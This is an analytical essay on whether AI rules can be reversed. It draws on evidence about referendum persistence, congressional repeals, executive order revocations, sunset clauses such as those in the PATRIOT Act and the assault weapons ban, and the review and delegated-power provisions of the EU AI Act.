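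A small trial may still miss political polarisation, one of the harms Guerreiro and colleagues have in mind, because it might appear only when much of the population uses a system. They also judge the outcome by society's beliefs about the risks, as if society had a single set of beliefs. But under deep uncertainty, the regulator's own experts would disagree about whether a system needed a trial and what the trial's results meant.

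Koh and Sanguanmoo, both at MIT, look for the rule that best protects the public when a regulator has no idea what a company will learn as it develops a technology. They assume that development is irreversible, that the company learns more than the regulator, and that it is more willing to take risks.

The danger in the model is "weak optimism", in which a company pushes ahead, sees no disaster and each time becomes just confident enough to continue. A regulator with the same beliefs would want to stop. This pattern is natural when the possible harm is rare and extreme, because the early stages look the same whether or not the technology is safe. In the model, a company that learns a little can do more damage than one that learns nothing.

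The proposed solution is a hard limit on how far companies may take the technology, with no tax on development below it. The regulator raises the limit when its own information is reassuring and lowers it when that information is worrying. A company that stops before reaching the limit does so for reasons that would also have persuaded the regulator, while one that reaches the limit has to stop, however confident it has become.

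The most useful result for the argument about reversible rules is that the regulator never has a reason to abandon this scheme halfway through, so the scheme can work without entrenchment. But this holds only as long as the regulator wants what the public wants. A new government with other priorities, or a regulator under an industry's influence, could raise the limit without new evidence, and lowering it again later would not remove the technology developed in between.

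### Waiting to legislate

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies option value to legislation itself. He points out that a legislature that declines to pass an AI bill can still pass one later, when it has seen where the problems are. He denies that waiting leaves AI unregulated, and counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, as well as consumer protection law and the courts. He concedes that companies may find the uncertainty costly, but argues that a hasty state law could leave them and everyone else worse off.

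This argument for waiting assumes that passing a law is the step that is hard to reverse. Where repeal is easy, much of the value of waiting disappears. In Listokin's example, adopting a policy that the government could drop after a year was slightly better than waiting for free information about it. Waiting also gives up the option to legislate if a later law would no longer work. For example, a law against publishing dangerous model weights is of little use once the weights are public.

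Rinehart says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risk. But the companies building the most advanced systems know the most about them, and a government may need a reporting law to learn what they know. Someone who accepts Rinehart's priority therefore has a reason to pass at least that law early. Detection is also of limited help if the disaster itself is the first clear sign of danger.

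### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that detailed rules are premature, but they think governments must use the waiting time to prepare. Under their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", a government would avoid heavy regulation for now while hiring experts, gathering information and giving its agencies flexible powers, so that it could regulate competently if it had to.

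They reject simply waiting because preparation takes years. An agency cannot recruit scarce specialists and set up secure testing during an emergency, and a panicked government may regulate harshly and badly. They reject strict early rules because governments are poor at predicting technology and regulatory regimes are "much stickier" than people expect. Unlike defenders of reversible rules, they do not rely on repeal to correct a bad first attempt.

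Winter and Bullock's proposals include reporting requirements, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months. The main cost of their strategy would fall on taxpayers, and Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit. They argue that a measure is justified even if it has only a 5% chance of improving a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution and would otherwise be wasted.

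Winter and Bullock also want agencies, instead of legislatures, to define which AI models a law covers. The governor of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model based on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition faster than the legislature could have passed another bill. Winter and Bullock accept that this gives unelected officials more power, and they would limit what the legislature delegates.

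Radical optionality requires the state's capacity to last while the rules remain easy to change, but capacity can also disappear or change hands. A reader who replied to Bullock (2026) pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices much of the technology industry, at will. The reader doubted that an agency could build expert staff under such conditions. Bullock also acknowledges a libertarian worry that agencies given the tools to regulate will find reasons to use them.

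It is also unclear how a government would know when to use the powers it had prepared. Winter and Bullock want it to act when the need becomes clear, but experts may disagree about a deeply uncertain risk until the harm has happened. Winter and Bullock suggest, among other measures, passing rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. This would reduce delay because legislators would not have to agree again in a crisis, but they would have to choose the trigger with today's knowledge.

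### Adaptive rules and extreme risks

Other scholars would regulate earlier. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a George Washington University paper, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, with regulators periodically reviewing their rules and changing them as information arrives. For extreme outcomes, good or bad, it adds a separate procedure in which regulators first specify the outcomes and then work through scenarios, so that they can imagine such events before one occurs. Regulators should also expect companies to evade the rules and opponents to campaign against them, and prepare to cope with harms they fail to prevent.

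Using scenario planning as a separate procedure for extreme outcomes makes sense, because a regulator cannot learn from repeated extinctions. But the procedure begins with a list of those outcomes, and under deep uncertainty the worst one may be missing. Even for the outcomes regulators foresee, scenario planning does not determine how much ordinary innovation they should give up to protect against a remote catastrophe.

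Adaptive rules may also fail to adapt. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* points out that the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to propose changes in response to technological breakthroughs and new risks, but does not oblige it to. Revision can also have little to do with learning, because a rule that can be changed in response to evidence can usually be changed in response to lobbying too. According to The Regulatory Review, civil society groups warned that changing the Act in response to American pressure could undermine protections they had fought for.

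### Pauses that might not end

If the damage from AI could be permanent and safety research needs time, the irreversibility effect seems to favour slowing the technology down. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for at least "building the brakes", by which Carlsmith means that governments and companies should develop the ability to restrain AI development if they find stronger evidence that safety requires it.

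A common objection to restraint is that rivals would race ahead. Carlsmith answers with an example of two countries that could each build superintelligent AI. The first country believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds the AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the first country has a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so the first country may well prefer to hold back too. Mutual restraint could then be stable, if each side sees the risk this way and trusts that the other does too. Carlsmith thinks neither condition is assured, and worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the danger at all, because authoritarian states would continue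 the research.

Another objection is that a pause may itself be hard to reverse. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, by Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*), argues that campaigning in general terms for a pause makes a permanent one more likely, and that a permanent pause would probably do more harm than good. Barnett distinguishes moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lifted from those that became indefinite bans. Scientists' voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 was soon lifted. He puts the chance of an indefinite de facto ban on AI at between 10% and 50%.

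With Gans's payoffs, the choice between banning and permitting AI can depend on whether the government would later lift the ban. Suppose that adoption is irreversible, that AI has a 20% chance of being harmful and that laboratory tests will settle the question by the second period. Permitting AI is worth 0.38 if companies adopt it fully. Banning it until the tests are finished is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if the government is certain to lift the ban after a good result. If that is uncertain, the ban is better than permission only when the chance of lifting it is above about 53%. At a one-in-two risk of permanence, the top of Barnett's range, the ban would be slightly worse than permission. But if the chance of harm is 30%, permission is worth −0.38, and the ban is better even if the government never lifts it.

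People who want a temporary pause because AI might do irreversible harm have good reason to make the pause easy to end, unless they think the danger is very great. They also need a plan for learning during the pause, which *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, presents as the reason for pausing. If researchers need access to more advanced systems to find out whether those systems are safe, a complete halt could keep them from finding the evidence that would justify ending it.

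### Limits that move with the evidence

An adjustable limit is meant to avoid both an uncontrolled race and a permanent ban. AI developers could agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They might measure ability using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Such an agreement would resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving limit, and it too would have the advantage that nobody has to decide now how far AI should eventually go. But it would need a number that tracks danger, and perplexity covers only part of what a model can do. Developers also train models by trial and reward, called reinforcement learning, which can make them better at difficult tasks without making them better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

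Koh and Sanguanmoo give a regulator the power to move the limit, because a developer that has seen no disaster may be too willing to continue. If developers decided among themselves whether their safeguards were adequate, they could raise the limit each time they reached it, based only on weak optimism.

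## Statistics on how long laws survive

In Listokin's main example, gambling on a new policy was worthwhile only if lawmakers repealed failures at a rate above about 23% a year. Most of the laws and orders that researchers have tracked disappear far more slowly. This weakens the objection that governments soon undo policy gains, but it weakens the reply almost as much, because the reply relies on governments to withdraw their mistakes.

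### Narrow wins and narrow defeats

Freitas-Groff (abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution) examined more than 800 policies put to close referendums in American states since 1900 to see whether each policy, or some version of it, was in force decades later. Every result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%.

Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last. Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump in outcomes at a cut-off. A proposal that gets 50.4% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.6%, and rain on polling day might have changed either result, but only the first becomes law. If policies just above the cut-off are much more likely to be in force 20 years later than policies just below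 it, the vote itself is almost certainly the reason.

A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Passage therefore raised the chance that a policy was in force a century later by about 40 percentage points. The 80% survival rate overstates this effect because about half of the surviving policies would probably have been in force even if voters had narrowly rejected them the first time.

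Right after the vote, every winning proposal is law and no losing one is, a gap of 100 percentage points. Over the next century the gap narrows by about 60 points, about 20 because winners are repealed and about 40 because losers are adopted later. A campaigner who wins a close vote therefore has more reason to worry that the policy would have been adopted later anyway than that opponents will repeal it. Many of the late adoptions happen within the first few years or decades, after which the gap closes very slowly.

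*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) used the same method on local votes about land conservation. Places that narrowly rejected a measure later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than places that narrowly approved one. Campaigners who tried again did not systematically revise their approach, although voters seemed to respond well to the revisions campaigners did make.

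Donors usually want to know the effect of funding a campaign, which is larger than the effect of winning a vote already on the ballot. Campaigners who narrowly lose often try again, and their later successes shrink the gap. Allowing for this, Freitas-Groff estimates the effect of a successful campaign at around 60 points, assuming that a win matters as much on the first attempt as on later ones. On average, passing a policy probably adds at least 100 years to the time it is in force, whereas organisations that advise donors had typically assumed about five.

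### Why the policies last

Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to fading attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to its ordinary level, and few people care enough to reopen the question, whichever way the vote went. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters changed their minds once a policy was in force, or that policies built up their own support. Policies with large expected effects on state budgets persisted about as much as the rest, so triviality alone does not explain why policies last.

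Inattention is a milder kind of entrenchment than regulatory capture, because no industry has to defend the rule, but it keeps both good and bad rules in place. Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in place, or absent, "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences".

If about a fifth of the winning policies had been repealed after 100 years, the average repeal rate was only about 0.2% a year. Failures could still have been repealed promptly if they were rare, but defenders of reversible rules expect first attempts to go wrong often. If four in five of these policies had been failures, as in Listokin's example, and every repeal had removed one of them, three-quarters of the failures would still have been in force a century later.

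Rejections last too. About 60% of the narrowly defeated policies were not in force after 100 years. A legislature that waits can still act later, as Rinehart says, but American states often did not return to policies their voters had narrowly rejected.

### Applying the results to AI

The study includes too few policies on any one subject to tell whether some kinds of regulation last longer than others, but some of its other results suggest how AI regulation might differ.

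Policies that had more news coverage before the election, or that directly affected more people, persisted somewhat less. AI gets a lot of attention, so governments may be more likely than usual to repeal an AI rule, and more likely to eventually pass one that was first defeated. But this attention may not extend to every AI rule. A ban on advanced AI would stay in the news, while a requirement to report test results in a certain format could drop out of it within weeks and might then last as long as any other obscure law. If so, the technical rules that go out of date fastest would also get the least scrutiny.

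The design is most informative about proposals that narrowly pass or fail. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, passing a policy had about a quarter less effect 100 years later if the policy had more than 55% support, because popular policies tend to pass eventually. An AI rule with broad support would therefore probably pass without any particular campaign. Campaigners can take more credit for a rule that passes narrowly, but nearly half the voters may think it is a mistake.

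Freitas-Groff counted later versions of the same policy but not looser substitutes. If a state rejected a law requiring audits of AI systems, insurers might demand audits, or courts might hold developers liable for skipping them. The state would count as having no policy even though its residents had much of the protection it would have provided, and the gap would overstate the law's effect. Freitas-Groff suspects this matters little, because the gap is similar across subjects, including those where substitutes should be easier to find.

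In Congress, bills that fail often pass later in a weaker form, and state taxes follow a similar pattern. This may be the closest parallel for AI, since legislators can adjust an AI bill's thresholds, exemptions and penalties until enough of them agree. A licensing bill that fails might return as a disclosure requirement. Passing the original bill would then have affected how strict the rule was more than whether there was one. However, Freitas-Groff's samples of legislation are smaller and cover a shorter period than the referendum data.

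Finally, a rule can become irrelevant while it is still in force. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies last so long that changes in technology may end their usefulness before politicians repeal them. That happened to the American law on home taping, and it could happen to an AI rule within a few years.

### Statutes and executive orders

Congress seldom repeals a major law outright. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. They used survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with a disease, to find out when repeal was likely.

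Party politics mattered most. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), an account of the same research, repeal is most likely when an ideologically united party takes control of Congress after a long time in the minority. When Republicans took control this way in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity roughly tripled the predicted chance of repeal. For a party that had controlled both houses throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

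New laws are also more likely than old ones to face repeal attempts. Patashnik (2020), in *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration*, names partisanship and recency as the two main influences on such attempts, and urges Democrats to consider durability when they design laws. If legislators follow that advice, laws whose supporters expect opposition will be harder to undo, whether or not the laws are good.

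Amendment is far more common than repeal. Congress makes tens of thousands of amendments to existing laws in each two-year term, most of them minor. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, argue that whether Congress soon changes a major law depends partly on the conditions under which it passed, such as divided government and disagreement between the House and the Senate. They also expect complex laws to change more, because their effects are uncertain at the outset. An ambitious AI statute would be complex and have uncertain effects, so it is more likely to be amended than repealed.

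Most executive orders survive too, even though a president acting alone can revoke them. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents alter their predecessors' orders, reports that presidents later changed half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31% and amending 21%. Less than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote the order. President Obama revoked nine of President George W. Bush's orders in 2009, and President Trump began by revoking eleven of Obama's in 2017.

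| Instrument | Period | How much governments withdrew or changed |
|---|---|---|
| State policies that narrowly won a referendum | Since 1900 | Just over 20% not in force after 100 years |
| Major federal statutes | 1877–2012 | 89 major repeals, about 1.3 per Congress |
| Executive orders | 1949–2013 | 31% revoked, 21% amended |
| Executive orders, excluding ceremonial ones | 1937–2020 | About 11% revoked in the next full presidential term |

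These figures are not directly comparable. The number of statutes repealed can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many major statutes were in force. Orders signed in 2012 had only a year to be counted among the 31%. Still, 11% over a four-year term is just under 3% a year, more than ten times the average rate for the referendum policies. The chance rises by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president comes from the other party.

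Biden's order on AI therefore lasted less time than most executive orders. But many orders deal with routine administration that later presidents don't care about, while contested orders can change whenever the presidency changes party. President Reagan barred American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions, and since then Democratic presidents have lifted the ban and Republican ones have restored it. If an AI order became a similar party symbol, it would probably be revoked and restored in the same way, and the average survival rate would be a poor guide to how long it would last.

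### Three long campaigns for repeal

*Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) examines the three largest drives since 1900 to repeal an American domestic policy. Mayhew and Yan chose these partly for their heavy newspaper coverage, so the cases are useful for studying how such attention affects a law.

The first repeal drive was against Prohibition. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the production and sale of alcohol, was ratified in 1919 and repealed in 1933. The second drive began after the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted trade unions. An attempt to repeal the whole act failed in 1949. Unions and their allies then concentrated on section 14b, which lets states forbid contracts that require workers to join or pay a union. Democratic platforms called for repeal of all or part of the act nine times between 1948 and 1980, but section 14b is still law. The third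 was the Republican drive against the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Obama signed in 2010, which failed in 2017.

Only the campaign to repeal Prohibition succeeded, although a constitutional amendment is the hardest kind of American law to change. This may be chance, since there are only three cases and all are extreme, but it suggests that the formal difficulty of repeal can matter less than how many people come to want it. It also shows that fame alone does not get a law repealed. Ragusa and Birkhead note that Congress held more than fifty votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act between 2013 and 2016, and the act survived them all.

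Even so, opponents who fail to repeal a law can change what it does. Patashnik points out that Republicans removed the Affordable Care Act's individual mandate, the requirement to have health insurance. States can also resist, and in February 2024 ten were still declining to expand Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Mayhew and Yan conclude that an act of Congress "can be just a first draft". All three disputes divided rural states from urban ones, which gave opponents of each law friendly state governments to work through. If opinion on an AI law did not divide this way, its opponents would have fewer such governments to help them resist it.

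Prohibition also gives the most reason of the three to hope that governments learn. Its critics in Congress argued from the start that it could not be enforced, and the country eventually repealed it. But repeal came only after 14 years, and support for it soared only in the early 1930s, when the Depression had also made the tax revenue and jobs from legal alcohol more attractive.

### Whether repeal removes the worse rules

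There is very little evidence on whether governments repeal bad rules at a higher rate than good ones. A direct test would need independent judgements of how well many rules were working, made before anyone decided whether to keep them, and then a record of which ones survived. The studies above record when a rule changed and who was in power, but not whether the rule was doing any good.

Their findings about timing point mostly to politics. A party's return to power after a long spell in opposition is not evidence that the laws passed in its absence have failed. *Between Two Fires* finds that presidents are less likely to alter earlier orders when Congress is hostile or united, or when their own approval is low, and that these limits are strongest for the biggest changes. An order that was doing serious harm might therefore survive because the president was unpopular.

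There are some signs that repealed laws tend to be obsolete ones. LegBranch reports that Congress often repeals wartime laws soon after the war ends. When Freitas-Groff excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect of passage grew, because states often repeal such policies. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 executive orders at once, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Removing obsolete rules is useful, but it is much easier than recognising that a rule still in use does more harm than good.

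The nearest thing to evidence of learning is a study of federal agencies, Carpenter and Lewis's *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004). It starts from the idea that politicians end an agency only after they have learned enough about it. If so, a new agency should be fairly safe at first and face more danger later, contrary to the old view that agencies become safer with age. Among federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, the risk of termination did not fall steadily with age, which fits the prediction.

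That pattern has other possible explanations. An agency's opponents may need several years to win an election, regardless of what anyone has learned. Politicians may also learn that an agency is useless to them rather than to the public, which is the sort of political information that worried Livermore. In the model, if closing an agency costs money, politicians are least likely to do so when the deficit is high, so they could know that an agency had failed and still keep it for years.

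Without good evidence that bad laws are repealed more often than good ones, it is safest to assume that an AI rule's chance of repeal depends mainly on who opposes it and when they gain power. A donor who expects a rule to do good should therefore count a higher repeal rate as a drawback, but should not assume that the rule will soon be repealed if it turns out badly.

### When a repeal is hard to undo

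A rule that is easy to withdraw may be hard to bring back. Suppose that each year a rule in force has a 10% chance of repeal and a repealed rule has a 10% chance of returning. Over the long run, the rule will be in force half the time. If the chance of return falls to 1%, it will be in force only about 9% of the time, even though repeal is no more likely than before.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 creates an imbalance of this kind for federal agency regulations. For a limited period, a simple majority in each house can pass a resolution disapproving a new regulation, and the Senate minority cannot filibuster the resolution. If the president signs it, the regulation is void, and the agency may not issue substantially the same regulation again unless a later law specifically authorises it. Passing such a law normally takes 60 votes in the Senate.

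The bar on reissue prevents an agency from issuing the same regulation again the next day and forcing Congress to repeat the process. But the act does not define "substantially the same", so an agency trying again has to guess how different its new rule must be. In 2001 Congress used the act to cancel a standard meant to prevent injuries from repetitive work and heavy lifting, and the agency that wrote it did not issue another in the following two decades.

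The same could happen to an AI reporting rule. Suppose an agency issued one late in a president's term, and a new Congress and president cancelled it before it produced any reports. If an accident later made the case for reporting obvious, the agency could not simply restore the rule. By issuing it early, the agency would have lost the power to issue it once there was evidence for it. In Listokin's reasoning, by contrast, a failed trial leaves the government free to try again.

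The Congressional Review Act can also protect regulation. If an agency loosens a rule and Congress disapproves the change, the agency may not loosen the rule in the same way again. In 2021, for example, Congress cancelled a regulation that had relaxed limits on methane leaks from oil and gas operations. Congress can use the act only against new regulations. A new Congress gets another chance to disapprove those issued in the last months of the old one, so regulations issued just before a change of government are the most exposed.

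Physical effects can also make a policy harder to reverse in one direction than in the other. In 2015 Obama ordered police forces to return certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles, and the Defense Department scrapped much of what came back. Trump revoked the order two years later, but police forces could not recover the scrapped vehicles. Presidents have revoked 21% of executive orders with direct consequences of this sort, such as selling land or moving property, compared with 30% of other orders. An order requiring a developer to delete a model's weights would belong to the first group, while an order requiring it to file reports would belong to the second.

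## The record of rules written to expire or be reviewed

Most of the policies in Freitas-Groff's study lasted because few people cared enough to reopen the question. A legislature can try to prevent that by requiring a review of a rule on a fixed date, or by letting officials change part of it without new legislation. American states have put expiry dates on well over a thousand public bodies since 1976, and the European Union has included regular reviews and delegated powers in its AI Act.

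### Who has to act, and what happens if nobody does

A sunset clause puts the burden on people who want to keep a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* describes sunset provisions as usually having a threat of termination, which forces legislators to act, and guidelines for evaluating past performance. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2024) explains that state law sets a date on which an agency will close. Reviewers assess whether the state still needs the agency, and the legislature has to pass a bill to keep it, typically for another 12 years. Colorado gives an agency one more year to wind up its affairs if the legislature doesn't renew it.

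Legislators can ignore the reviewers, and some sunset clauses involve no review. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, considers clauses without review suitable for emergencies such as pandemics.

A rule with a review clause stays in force unless lawmakers change it, whatever the review finds. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and oversees their application, must assess the AI Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year, and broader matters such as governance every four years. It can then propose amendments, but the European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must pass them.

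The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The Commission can adjust that number under a delegated power, which lets officials change part of a law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates the procedure. The Commission notifies Parliament and the Council of a change, and either can block it within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Otherwise the change takes effect. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time, but changes already in force remain.

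A time-limited trial lets a few participants operate under special rules. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) counts two kinds among the AI Act's instruments for regulatory learning: sandboxes, in which companies develop systems under a regulator's supervision, and tests in real-world conditions. Under the Act as passed in 2024, a company that wants to test a high-risk system outside a sandbox submits a plan to a national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company can go ahead, unless national law rules out silent approval. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six.

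| Mechanism | Who starts a change | Evidence required | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Legislators, by voting to renew or amend | Whatever the clause specifies, sometimes nothing | The rule expires |
| Review clause | The reviewing body, by proposing an amendment | An evaluation, usually with no pass mark | The rule stays |
| Delegated power in the EU | The Commission | The conditions written into the law | The rule stays, but once the Commission adopts a change, legislators' silence lets it through |
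| Time-limited trial | A company or regulator, by proposing a plan | A plan beforehand and usually a report afterwards | The ordinary rules return |

Regulators learn more about products than about rules from European trials of this kind. National authorities report on their sandboxes every year, but nobody has to change the law as a result. A court stopped the American experiment on stock-exchange fees, which would have tested the rule itself.

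### State sunset laws since the 1970s

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. Five years later Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, surveyed all 35 states it counted as having one. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reports the results. The states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies, abolishing almost one in five, modifying one in three, and renewing most of the rest with little or no change.

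The average review of a state agency cost nearly $12,000, and the median one took 500 hours of staff time. At that average, states spent roughly $60,000 on reviews for each agency they abolished, not adjusted for inflation. Some of those agencies had already stopped functioning. Of the sixteen agencies Mississippi scheduled for review in 1980, only one was still active.

Sunset reviews could also improve agencies without abolishing them. In 1979 the Miami Herald reported that Florida's medical board was failing to discipline irresponsible doctors. A sunset review confirmed the problem, and legislators tightened the board's procedures. In a survey, officials in a third of the states said they had seen agencies improve themselves before a review began, and officials in two-thirds named greater efficiency and accountability as a main benefit. These answers deserve less weight because the officials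 ran the reviews and the organisation that surveyed them had campaigned for sunset laws.

The same officials also acknowledged weaknesses. Almost half of the states lacked adequate information on how agencies were performing. Alabama's House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours in 1977, and repeated the exercise a year later. A third of the states heard only from the licensed professions that the agencies regulated. Legislators in most states usually accepted the reviewers' recommendations, but when they refused, the main reason was pressure from professional associations. If only AI companies attended the review of an AI rule, legislators might learn a lot about the cost of complying and nothing about the harm the rule had prevented.

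The intervals between reviews are also long. In Listokin's example, a trial that took four years to judge was already not worth running. In 1982 Texas reviewed its agencies every twelve years, the longest cycle of any state. Stephens recommended that states adding programmes to their schedules lengthen the cycle to eight or ten years so that reviewers could keep up.

Several states gave up on sunset laws. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, and North Carolina dropped automatic termination in 1981. According to the Center for Effective Government, South Carolina ended its sunset reviews in 1998 after finding that they cost far more than the state gained by closing programmes. The Center also cites a survey of 45 states in which 32 had tried a sunset process and 16 had abandoned it. By another count, however, only five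 states had repealed their sunset laws by 2014. The two counts may define sunset laws differently, since some states have no fixed schedule and attach expiry dates only to selected laws.

South Carolina judged its reviews by their effect on the budget. Budget effect is a poor test of a safety rule, but a legislature paying for the reviews may apply it anyway.

### A surveillance law and a gun law

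Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, traces the expiry date to unease in both parties about expanding police powers so much. The bill's supporters needed some of the doubters' votes, and a promise to reconsider helped win them.

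In 2006 Congress made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent. It set a new expiry date for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders to hand over business records. Between 2009 and 2019 it extended them six more times, sometimes for only a few months. For most of this period the public could not judge the business-records power, because the National Security Agency was secretly using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

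Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, exposed the programme in 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Because the power was due to expire in June 2015, critics could demand changes as a condition of renewal, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Here the expiry date helped legislators act on evidence, but that evidence became public because of a leak, after Congress had renewed the power several times without bringing it to light.

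The remaining powers finally lapsed in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on terms. Part of the dispute was about the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, which had taken place under a different section of the law.

The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 was written to expire after ten years. It stopped the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, but people could keep and resell those made earlier, including tens of millions of magazines. Christopher Koper, a criminologist, evaluated the ban for the Justice Department shortly before it expired. He found that criminals were using the banned weapons less, but he saw no similar decline in their use of large magazines. He thought renewing the ban would probably have only a small effect on gun violence, and that it was too early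 to judge the ban firmly because so much of the old stock remained.

In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the federal assault weapons ban, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against the amended bill, and the Senate rejected it. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, so the ban expired that September.

Koper's findings were too tentative to settle the matter. The ban lapsed because its opponents controlled the timetable in one chamber and could let it expire by doing nothing. In the surveillance case, the leaders of Congress wanted renewal, and few legislators wanted to risk being blamed for an attack if they let a power expire. A donor predicting whether a temporary AI rule will survive therefore needs to know who is likely to control the legislature's agenda on the expiry date, as well as whether the rule is working.

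### Expiry dates for laws written in a crisis

Romano, a law professor at Yale, proposes making sunset clauses standard in financial regulation. Congress usually passes major financial laws during or just after a crisis, before anyone understands the causes, and is slow to correct them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a response to accounting scandals, required companies to have auditors vouch for their internal controls. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from this requirement, despite wide agreement that the law had serious problems. An AI law passed in the weeks after a disaster might have similar problems and take as long to correct.

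The proposal works as follows:

1. The statute sets an expiry date and the criteria for judging it. For a banking law, these might be whether banks have become safer and whether small businesses pay more for credit.
2. Congress and the president appoint a panel of outside experts, with a budget and the power to obtain information from agencies and companies.
3. The panel recommends that Congress renew, revise or repeal the law.
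4. If the responsible committees do not bring the recommendation or their own version to a vote by a deadline, it goes to the full chamber automatically.
5. The law expires unless Congress votes to keep it.

Romano adapted the scheme from Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who rejected automatic expiry. Breyer feared that a minority could end a programme with majority support by blocking the vote, so under his version the programme would continue if Congress did nothing. Romano keeps the expiry date but would limit debate to prevent a filibuster.

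The main reply comes from John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia. Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that investors are numerous and badly organised, while the financial industry is rich and cohesive. A crisis briefly gives politicians a reason to organise investors and pass reforms. Attention then fades, and the industry regains its influence over how agencies apply the law. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Coffee (2018) reported that regulators had never implemented many of the reforms in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and that others had been partly undone. According to Romano, Coffee opposes sunset clauses and would leave agencies to correct the flaws in crisis laws. On this view, the decisive vote under a sunset clause would come when the public is weakest.

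Romano answers that if industry does dominate the agencies, a public review in Congress is even more desirable, because hearings attract reporters and would be harder for one lobby to control. If agencies do eventually correct most flaws, a deadline would make them do it sooner.

The state reviews give Coffee some support. In 70% of the states that Common Cause surveyed, the average public hearing drew 25 people or fewer. A hearing on a national AI law would draw more people, but perhaps not if it concerned a technical standard that had dropped out of the news.

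Dodd-Frank's erosion also shows that an industry can weaken a law with no expiry date, but a sunset clause would make this easier. Lobbyists have to win over an agency or a majority of legislators to weaken a permanent statute, whereas an expiring one lapses if they can prevent a vote on renewal, as opponents of the gun ban did. The automatic vote is therefore the most important part of Romano's scheme, because without it the law could lapse even if the expert panel recommended renewal.

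Legislators seldom choose to write laws that expire or require review. Romano points out that a sunset clause hands control of a law to a future Congress, and that politicians grow attached to laws that bear their names. Legislators may therefore attach sunset clauses mostly to laws they already doubted, so comparing how long temporary and permanent laws survive is weak evidence of the clause's own effect.

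### Reviews and delegated powers in EU law

European legislators have preferred review clauses. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, checked eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria and summarised the results in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025). The laws cover online platforms, data sharing, computer chips, cybersecurity, the resilience of banks' computer systems, and AI. The criteria concern how officials monitor a law's effects, what prompts them to revise it, what they can change and who takes part.

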